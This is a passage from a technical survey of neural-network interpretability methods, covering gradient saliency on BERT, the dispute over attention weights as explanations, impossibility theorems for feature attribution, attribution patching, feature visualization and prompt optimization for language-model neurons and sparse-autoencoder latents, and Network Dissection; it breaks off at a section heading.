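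Gradient length, the simplest method, worked best on BERT. It scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule, and 0.87 at worst. Some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. Averaging the entries of the same gradients scored 0.46 at best, probably because the mean measures the gradient only along the direction in which all entries increase equally, and that direction has no special significance. Bastings and colleagues think Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time because they used the mean.

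The results of integrated gradients also depended on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, the method did exactly as badly on BERT as gradient times input. Using the mask token as the baseline raised its precision on the single-token rule from 0.29 to 0.71. The padding token raised that precision to 0.79 but lowered precision on the ordered pair to 0.14. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 changed little.

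All the scores come from a single training run per model, on English texts with two possible labels, and only from models that used the shortcut. The X-ray experiments also included models that did not rely on a shortcut, and the maps for those models often highlighted a tag that the model ignored. Gradient length may do the same on text, and its precision in the table would not show it.

### The dispute over attention weights

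Attention weights seemed to explain a model's output without any extra method, because the model computes them anyway, and researchers had long displayed them as heatmaps. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether words with large weights are responsible for the output.

Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions and produce a state h_t for each position t. One attention layer then combines the states:

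h = Σ_t α_t h_t

where the α_t are the attention weights. A final layer turns h into a prediction. If the weights explain the prediction, they argued, then they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different prediction.

Attention weights and gradients agreed only weakly. Their average rank correlation was 0.37 on IMDB reviews, and on messages about hockey and baseball it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Scores from deleting one word at a time gave similar results. The correlation rose to around 0.65 on both datasets when the researchers replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. A likely cause is that an LSTM's state at each word also contains information about the neighbouring words, so the attention weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone.

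The researchers then changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the network. In one negative review, the model put much of its attention on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability of a positive label. The researchers found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same probability, and they wrote that the two words could not both be responsible. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

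Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiment with swapped attention weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters trained jointly with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each review, adjusting about 179 numbers to preserve a single output. Nobody had shown that a working model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the original one false.

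Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. Setting all the weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Shuffling the weights should therefore have little effect on tasks like the news articles. Retraining with different random seeds also changed the weights, sometimes a lot, and Jain and Wallace had not measured this ordinary variation.

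Next they trained a complete adversarial model a to imitate the predictions of a base model b with different attention, by minimizing

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term measures how far the predictions differ, the second measures how far the attention weights differ, and λ sets the balance between them. This worked, though the weights could not move as far as in the earlier search without affecting the predictions. On IMDB, the adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, no worse than the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69.

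The last test used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDB, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.700 with an adversary's. The pattern was similar for SST. But on records of anaemia patients, the adversary's weights worked as well as the LSTM's.

The experiments measure different things, so their results are compatible. Shuffling the attention weights while holding the states fixed shows how much one trained model's output depends on those weights. The trained adversary shows that two models can make the same predictions with different attention weights, so the task does not determine the weights, but this reveals little about how either model works. The test with the simpler network shows that the LSTM's attention weights pick out words that are useful for the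 task, which they could do even if the LSTM's own prediction barely depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true account of the model's reasoning from attention.

Later work qualified both sides. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) objects that the rank correlation Jain and Wallace used gives too much influence to the many words with tiny weights, whose order is mostly noise. Attention agreed better with gradients in an LSTM modified to keep the states at different positions more distinct. This makes sense because any set of weights gives nearly the same average when the states are nearly the same. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to extend the adversarial method to question answering and to judging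 whether one sentence follows from another.

Most of this evidence concerns a single attention layer on top of an LSTM. Transformers have many heads in every layer, and after the first layer the vector at each position mixes information from several words, so the likely cause of Jain and Wallace's weak correlations is present in transformers too. A head can also put a large weight on a position and copy almost nothing from it if the transformed vector there is short. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposed corrections for such problems, including one that accounts for the length of these vectors. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who had asked why anyone worried about attention when saliency methods already existed.

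### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Saliency methods have their own limits, some of them provable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, two properties that the methods' inventors had presented as strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it scores each feature in a sum of single-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, as though that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

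The theorem concerns a user who looks at a feature's score and tries to tell which of two ways the model behaves near the input, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Call one behaviour the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when it is false, each for the worst model in the class. For every complete and linear method and every rule for reading its scores,

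specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, so it already reaches this limit.

A model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 4 shows why. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 6 at x = 2, then falls by 1 for each further unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 4 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 4 for both. But raising the feature slightly above 4 increases A's output and decreases B's. The score depends only on the outputs at the two endpoints, while the user is asking about the slope at the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because it lets the researchers add up such functions without changing any feature's score.

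The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any of the local behaviours under test with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition. Embeddings are continuous, so the theorem can apply to a text model, and the researchers extend it to groups of features, such as all the entries of one token's embedding.

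The guarantee it rules out would have to hold for every model in the class, and training might never produce anything like model B. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables but no better than guessing on images. None of the datasets contained text, and the questions concerned changes to single pixels, so the results do not conflict with gradient length's success at finding planted words in BERT.

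Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, they recommend defining the exact question and then running the model on many altered inputs. This is reliable but can take a lot of compute. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark.

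*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof is by contradiction and starts from the observation that equally good models may rely on different features. If two words nearly always appear together, one training run may produce a model that uses the first word, and another run may produce one that uses the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it cannot be stable. Wiegreffe and Pinter had seen something similar when a new random seed changed the attention weights.

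### Attribution patching

Activation patching follows the advice to run the model on altered inputs, except that the researcher alters an internal activation. The difficulty is the number of activations. A model with 96 layers has 192 attention and feed-forward outputs at each position, so a 100-token prompt has 19,200, and each needs its own run. Testing individual neurons would take far more runs.

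Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these runs with an estimate:

effect ≈ (a_new − a_old) · ∂S/∂a

Here a_old is the activation on the current prompt, a_new is its value on the other prompt, and S is the output of interest. The gradient is evaluated at a_old. One run on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so testing more activations takes little extra computation.

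In the landmark example, let S be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) on that prompt and (5, −1) on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the gradient of S with respect to the activation is (0.4, −0.5). The estimated effect of swapping in the Eiffel Tower activation is 3 × 0.4 + (−2) × (−0.5) = 2.2 in favour of "Paris". A researcher can check this estimate by making the swap and measuring the actual change in S.

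Attribution patching computes gradient times (input minus baseline) with the sign reversed. It has two advantages over using the formula on images. The baseline is another prompt instead of a black image or mask token, so the comparison is with the model's behavior on real text. Researchers can also measure the estimate's error by running the full patch, whereas no one knows the correct saliency map for an image.

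The estimate can be far off, because a swap is often a large change and a gradient describes a small one. Take a head that chooses between two positions, where its weight on the first is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and z is the difference between their matching scores. Let S be 10w. On the current prompt z is 6, so w is 0.9975 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0247 for S. On the other prompt z is −6. The estimate is −12 × 0.0247, or about −0.3. The swap really moves the head's attention to the other position and lowers S by 9.95. A researcher who ranked components by the estimate would probably discard this one.

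Opposing effects can also hide a component. Suppose an activation a raises S by 2a along one route and lowers it by 2a along another, but the second route levels off once a reaches 1. At a = 0 the slopes cancel, so the estimated effect of any swap is zero, but a swap to a = 4 would raise S by 8 − 2 = 6.

Overestimates are less harmful than underestimates. If z goes from 0 to 12, the estimate is 30, although S can rise by only about 5. But a full patch will expose this mistake, because the overestimated component ends up near the top of the list. Underestimates can go unnoticed because nobody runs a full patch on a component with an estimate near zero.

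Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) focused on these false negatives in AtP\*. In what they describe as the first systematic comparison of fast alternatives to activation patching, attribution patching clearly outperformed the others. They also identified two kinds of failure that cause significant false negatives, and changed the method to address each. The corrected version performed even better and was still fast enough to use on large models. They also provide a way to bound the probability that the estimates have missed an important component, which saliency maps for photographs never had.

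These attribution methods require a single number S that represents the output. S is easy to choose when the output is one word, such as the next word after "The Colosseum is in". For a long answer, researchers can add up the log-probabilities of all its tokens, but the total may then obscure a component that matters only for one crucial word among hundreds of routine ones. Computing a separate S for each token avoids this problem but produces hundreds of attribution maps.

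Gradients can understate a question's influence when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose the question says that a train leaves at 3 o'clock and travels for two hours, and the model writes "3 + 2 = 5" before answering "5". If the written step stays fixed, a gradient from the answer may give nearly all the credit to that step and almost none to the question, even though the step came from the question. Gradients can't be traced back through the choice of a token because that choice is discrete and has no slope. To measure the question's influence through the written reasoning, a researcher has to change the departure time and let the model write its reasoning again. If the program picks tokens at random, she has to repeat this many times and compare how often each answer appears.

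## Feature visualization by optimizing the input

Feature visualization starts from a unit and constructs an input that activates it as strongly as possible, whereas a saliency map starts from an existing input. Researchers have used feature visualization on InceptionV1 to find units for fur, wheels and balls. The method made little progress on large language models until 2024, because it depends on changing the input gradually and text can only change one whole token at a time.

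### Climbing towards a stronger activation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2009 as activation maximization. If a(x) is a unit's activation on input x, the goal is to find

x\* = argmax_x a(x)

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the usual procedure. The program starts from random noise and takes many small steps along the gradient:

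x_(t+1) = x_t + ε ∂a/∂x_t

where ε is the step size. Training a network uses nearly the same calculation, except that training changes the weights and this changes the picture.

The researcher has to choose what *a* stands for. For a channel, it is usually the average over the channel's grid. For a class such as "Siberian husky", it could be the class's probability or its score before conversion to a probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better pictures by optimizing the score. One possible reason is that a program can raise the husky's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, without adding anything husky-like to the picture. If three classes each have a score of 2, raising the husky's score to 4 gives it a probability of 0.79, but so does lowering the other two scores to 0.

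Without further constraints, the result doesn't look like a photograph, because nothing in the procedure requires it to. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture optimized for the "bell pepper" class of CaffeNet, an older image classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise.

The noise arises partly because the input has so many pixel values. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of InceptionV1's 150,000 inputs, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign would be invisible to a person but would add 15 to the sum. Another likely cause, according to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, is that filters that move more than one pixel at a time, and pooling steps, leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the program then copies into the picture. They add that nobody fully understands why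 the noise forms.

The remedy is a regularizer, a penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural pictures:

x\* = argmax_x (a(x) − R(x))

One common penalty, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1. The penalty discourages noise but also real edges, since a plain grey row would score 0. Blurring the picture at every step has a similar effect.

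Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step. Patterns that work only at one exact position then score poorly, so the optimization produces more robust ones.

The strongest regularizers use a second network that has learned what photographs look like. In one version, a generator network turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the program optimizes the code instead of the pixels. The pictures are far more realistic, but it is hard to tell which parts reflect the unit and which reflect the generator. At the extreme, a researcher could allow only real photographs, which amounts to searching a dataset for the ones that activate the unit most.

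Optimization is supposed to have an advantage over searching a dataset for the examples that activate a unit most. If those examples all show birds on branches, a researcher can't tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. An image optimized from noise should contain only what raises the activation.

An optimized picture may show only one of several things that activate a unit. For one InceptionV1 channel, the picture seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several pictures at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these pictures had no eyes, but they shared a fur texture. Dataset photographs broadly supported the idea that the channel responds to this texture, and one showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. The researchers still needed the photographs as a check because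 the added term can introduce details unrelated to the unit.

### What people can predict from the pictures

These pictures convinced many researchers that they could see what a unit detects. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the pictures help people predict how a unit will respond.

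The experiment used channels from many layers of InceptionV1. On each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel, some of which activated it very strongly and some very weakly. The participant then looked at two new photographs and guessed which one activated the channel strongly. The reference images were optimized images in one condition and ImageNet photographs, a simple baseline, in another.

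Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized pictures and 92% of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ordering. When people saw just one strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 65% for an optimized picture and 73% for a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that the researchers or the method's inventors had picked as especially interpretable scored slightly higher than random ones, but not significantly so. This is evidence against the idea that published visualizations look informative only because someone selected the best.

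The researchers made the task as easy as they could by taking both query photographs from the extremes of the channel's activation range. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical result, and they don't cover intermediate activations.

The task also gave photographs an advantage. If dogs in ImageNet usually stand on grass, a participant can pick the right query by looking for grass, even if the channel responds only to fur. Optimized pictures are meant to remove such coincidences, but that doesn't help when the test queries contain them too. Borowski and colleagues reasonably chose natural queries because people want to understand what models do with natural inputs. Their result shows that photographs are better for predicting a channel's behavior on similar photographs, but not which kind of reference would be better when the usual coincidence is missing, as with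 a dog on a beach.

### Another route through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied how the network itself processes the optimized pictures. If an optimized picture for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does.

They tested this on the class units in InceptionV1's last layer, where the right answer is known. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations from two images and rescaled it so that 1 means the images are as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are only as similar as photographs of different classes. For example, if the correlation in some layer is 0.30 for two cat photographs, 0.10 for a cat and an airplane, and 0.12 for a cat and the optimized cat picture, the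 optimized picture scores (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1.

Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized pictures scored about 0, meaning that the activations from a cat photograph resembled those from the optimized cat picture no more than they resembled those from a picture of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues found that the network processes optimized pictures differently from natural images, even in layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. They would have accepted a mismatch in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours. They concluded that the pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports, since Borowski's participants did learn something from such pictures. The test also covered only class units, while most researchers use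 the method on hidden units. Still, the difference in processing makes it hard to treat an optimized picture as a typical example of what a unit responds to.

The same researchers showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations display almost anything while leaving its behavior on photographs essentially unchanged.

They also proved a theorem about what a maximum can reveal. Suppose a user knows the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, along with the values of those activations, f_max and f_min. The user wants to predict the activation f(x) on some other input. Always guessing the midpoint can never be wrong by more than

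(f_max − f_min) / 2

According to the theorem, no other way of reading the visualization guarantees a smaller error. For every unit, there is another with the same maximum and minimum, and the user's predictions for that other unit are off by at least this much on some input. The result holds for neural networks in general and for networks trained to fit data. The user can't even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

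Two very simple units show the difficulty. Let x₁ measure how much fur a picture contains and x₂ how many eyes, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both units have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical and show plenty of fur and eyes. On a picture with fur and no eyes, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. A shared guess of 0.5 is off by 0.4 for both, and any other shared guess is further off for one of them.

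This theorem concerns the worst case, as does the one about complete and linear attribution methods. Borowski's 82% suggests that many trained units behave better than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, including dataset examples.

### Why the method stalled on text

A program can't change a token by a small amount, so the obvious workaround is to optimize the embeddings, which are continuous, and then look up the nearest real tokens.

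Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, optimized input vectors to activate neurons in a small recurrent network that reads image captions. The optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the closest real word, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Replacing each vector with its nearest word therefore changed the input drastically, and the resulting phrases activated the neurons less than phrases found by a simple search of the captions.

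Their better method optimizes a mixture of words at each position and gradually forces it towards a single word. The program keeps a list of probabilities p over the vocabulary and feeds the network the weighted average of the words' embeddings. The weights are

softmax((log p + g) / τ)

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, g is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls over time. Take three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and ignore the noise. At a temperature of 1, the weights equal the probabilities. At 0.1, the first word has over 99% of the weight. Researchers call this the Gumbel-softmax trick.

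On 160 randomly chosen neurons, it found five-word phrases with higher activations than the caption search did. For one neuron, the caption search found "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48, and optimization produced "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with an activation of 64. Half of the network predicted what the captioned picture looked like, and the optimized phrases for that half rarely contained words like "a" and "and". The caption search didn't reveal this because nearly all real captions are grammatical.

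Optimizing the input did not work well on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, started from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated a neuron and used an optimizer to change the words. The results were unpredictable, even though more freedom to change the sentence should have allowed higher activations. Often the optimizer could not even recover the starting activation. Changing only one word worked better but still failed for some neurons.

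Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely causes. In one sentence, they tried every word in the vocabulary at one position and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. The weight of "hands" in the mixture had dropped very low early on and never recovered. By the end, only three word fragments remained as options, and none of them activated the neuron much. A mixture can mislead in this way because the network never receives mixtures as input in practice. If two tokens have the embeddings 1 and −1, an equal mixture is 0, and a neuron that responds only near 0 will respond to the mixture but to neither token.

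The word "for" activated another neuron most strongly. The words with the most similar embeddings hardly activated it, so the gradient could not guide the optimization towards "for" until the input was already very close to it.

The same procedure worked fairly well on a different task, recovering a sentence from the activations of a whole BERT layer. Bäuerle and Wexler took this as a sign that the approach had no major conceptual flaw. A whole layer supplies many numbers to match, so it probably guides the search much more than a single neuron does.

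### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

*Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) introduces Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which considers only prompts made of real tokens instead of using vectors that lie between tokens. EPO uses gradients to decide which prompts to try. It extends the 2023 method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

Activation alone leads to gibberish on text, much as it leads to noise in images, so EPO adds a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt t of n tokens, it maximizes

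L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of t)

Here f(t) is the unit's activation. A token's cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the language model assigns to that token given the ones before it. A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 contributes 6.9. λ sets how heavily fluency is weighted.

Nobody knows the best λ for a unit in advance, so EPO searches with several at once. Thompson and colleagues used eight values between 0.1 and 10 on the open model Pythia-12B, with these steps:

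1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. For each prompt, calculate the gradient of L_λ and use it to estimate the effect of putting each token in the vocabulary at each position. Keep the 512 most promising tokens per position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt. In each copy, replace one token with one of the promising candidates.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies, and measure the activation and the cross-entropy of each.
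5. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts but one and continue from there, which helps the search to escape from dead ends.

Step 2 uses the same estimate as attribution patching, with token embeddings in place of internal activations. The estimate can be badly wrong here too, but EPO uses it only to make a shortlist, and step 4 reveals any estimate that is too high. EPO can still miss a good token if the estimate for that token is too low.

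The researchers studied one neuron in layer 10 in detail. These are some of the prompts that EPO found for it:

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |

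For comparison, 12-token stretches of the Pile, a large text collection used to train Pythia, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and few exceed 6. Which prompt scores highest depends on λ. With λ = 0.1, the last prompt scores 9.36 and the first 6.99, but with λ = 1, the last scores 2.45 and the first 3.86.

The neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example, including the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". It responds more strongly when a prompt combines several such phrases, as in "ie for example". A researcher would have to search a lot of ordinary text to find that combination. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the highest-activating passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile.

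However, when Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on this neuron from different random prompts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. This variation matters because the neuron is polysemantic. Almost all the prompts that produce activations above 5 have to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5. A researcher whose only run ended at 2.4 might therefore have misidentified what the neuron responds to.

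That neuron was also unusually easy to interpret. The researchers ran EPO once on each of six others, which they had not hand-picked. For one in layer 12, the reasonably fluent prompt that activated it most strongly was "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un", and few people could guess from this what the neuron responds to.

EPO's advantage over searching real text also shrinks when its prompts have to resemble real text. Thompson and colleagues chose 350 random directions in the residual stream, 50 in each of seven layers, and looked for inputs that matched each one. EPO beat a search of 100 million tokens when there was no limit on the prompts' cross-entropy, but did slightly worse than the search when the limit was 6.

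### Sparse autoencoder latents as targets

Later studies mostly used latents instead of neurons. Latents are the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and each is meant to have one meaning. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) includes 205 latents from Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and one of Meta's Llama models. They were chosen to differ in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to one token or a whole passage.

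The comparison included only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO's best prompt in that range had a higher activation than the strongest corpus example for 95% of the latents. It also had a higher activation than prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was given those examples and a description of the latent, for 97% of the latents.

These figures look much better than EPO's result on random directions, but the limits and targets differ. Graham and colleagues chose their limits to match human text, while Thompson's group regarded a cross-entropy of 6 as roughly the edge of normal for its 12-token prompts. Some of the 95% may therefore come from prompts that few people would write. A latent is also more likely than a random direction to correspond to something a prompt can express.

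EPO changes one token at a time, so it can miss better prompts that require two changes at once. Changing half of a two-token word usually makes the text worse, even if changing both halves would improve it. Graham and colleagues periodically had other models rewrite the prompts. In one version, GPT-4o proposed variations. In the other, the program kept the tokens that activated the latent most and some random ones, and a second language model filled in the rest. These versions beat plain EPO on 57% and 60% of the latents.

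Some optimized prompts showed that earlier descriptions of latents were inaccurate. The corpus examples that most strongly activated one latent suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but optimized prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more. Another latent had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. EPO found that it responded mostly to the number 1, which GPT-4o missed.

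Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) ran a larger comparison in *ADAPT*, on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, also called ADAPT, first builds prompts by adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability and keeping the prompts that activate the latent most. It then improves these prompts with two kinds of token swap, one guided by gradients and one by the language model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that one early success doesn't displace the rest.

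ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents and than EPO on 78.6%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%, although EPO had beaten GCG on 92% in ContextBench. Different scoring explains much of this reversal. ContextBench excluded prompts outside its fluency range, which removed most of GCG's prompts, while Cardoso's group compared activations alone. Cardoso's group also let GCG improve six prompts independently and took the best.

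Cardoso and colleagues then examined how much the gradient helps in finding successful token swaps. On a sample of 50 latents, successful swaps came almost evenly from all of the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest, whereas a good guide would have ranked most of them near the top. The gradient still has some value, because the largest improvements tended to come from the top ranks. The language model's own predictions also led to many good swaps that the gradient had ranked low, especially ones involving punctuation and formatting.

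GCG did better in 62% of comparisons when it started from a prompt written by a language model rather than from random tokens. Even among runs that started from the same prompt, the final activation typically varied by a fifth of the latent's highest activation in the dataset. Searches on latents therefore need several restarts, just as the search on the "example" neuron did.

In the last test, adding a fluency penalty with λ = 1 to GCG made no significant difference to how interpretable raters found the prompts, although most work on text had assumed that such a penalty helps, as regularizers do for images. Three raters, one of whom was an author, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Larger penalties made it harder to reach high activations, and ratings correlated with activation at 0.645. A garbled prompt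 can still contain a recognizable word, unlike an image full of noise.

ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than GCG's. ADAPT applies a fluency penalty too, mostly in its later rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty contributed. Before scoring the prompts, the raters had also read an explanation of each latent and seen the dataset examples that activated it most strongly. Recognizing a known pattern is easier than discovering it, and it is a weaker test than predicting activations on new images, as Borowski's participants had to do.

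Optimization can answer some questions that a corpus search can't easily answer. Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to look for a prompt that activated both a latent for Marvel films and one for magnets, and it produced a garbled phrase containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. But each question needs its own search, which takes about 80 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, running a separate search for each of the roughly 16,000 latents in a single layer's dictionary would take 15 days, whereas one pass through a corpus can record the strongest examples for all of them.

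## Describing a unit from its strongest examples

The most direct way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large dataset through the model, keep the inputs that activate the unit most, and name what they have in common. If a channel's top twenty photographs all show table lamps, a researcher calls the channel a lamp detector. The procedure needs no gradients, and it works the same way on text as on images because nobody has to construct the examples. But the examples depend on the dataset, and they come from the top of the unit's activation range, so they may be a small and unusual fraction of the inputs that activate it.

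### Matching channels to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person who names the pattern with a calculation. They assembled a dataset called Broden, whose pictures have labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They then treated every channel of a convolutional network as a possible detector for each of 1,197 concepts:

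1. Run all the pictures through the network and find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that have the concept's label, over the whole dataset:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

4. Give the channel the label with the highest IoU (intersection over union), provided it is above 0.04.

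Suppose the pictures contain 10 million pixels, so that the channel marks about 50,000. Lamps cover 80,000 pixels, and the channel marks 20,000 of these. The IoU for "lamp" is 20,000 / (50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000) = 0.18. Bedrooms cover 1,000,000 pixels, and the channel marks 45,000 of these, so the IoU for "bedroom" is 45,000 / 1,005,000 = 0.045. Although 90% of the channel's marked pixels are in bedrooms, it gets the label "lamp" because it leaves most bedroom pixels unmarked. But the cut-off is lenient, since an overlap of just over 5,000 pixels, a tenth of what the channel marks, would be enough to call it a lamp detector.

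Crowd workers checked the labels against the 15 image regions that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognize places. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37%, compared with 82% of labels written by people, because Broden, the dataset that supplies the labels, has few words for the simple patterns found there.

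Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single channels. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, because a matching change to the next layer would leave the network's output the same. The labels therefore reflect something about the individual channels and not just the information in the layer.

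### Larger image models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger models are easier to describe. They might be, since they have more units and could use one per feature. The study used the task from Borowski's experiment, in which people guess which of two new photographs activates a unit strongly. It had more than 1,900 participants and covered about 84 units in each of nine models. The models ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from 400 million images instead of ImageNet's one million.

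Participants given photographs as references were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not significant. The newest designs, including a vision transformer, scored below InceptionV1. Models that classified more accurately were no easier to interpret.

As in Borowski's experiment, the two new photographs were extreme cases. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the task with photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it was close to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, since only about 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million activate it more.

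Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder photographs might activate the unit for a different reason than the reference images did, which would make the task unfair. They thought this unlikely because each unit's activations formed a single smooth distribution without a separate peak at the top. But a unit could respond strongly to cats and somewhat less to cars without a gap between the two sets of activations. In that case, the drop in accuracy would show that a description based on the strongest examples leaves out the unit's response to cars.

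### One neuron on four datasets

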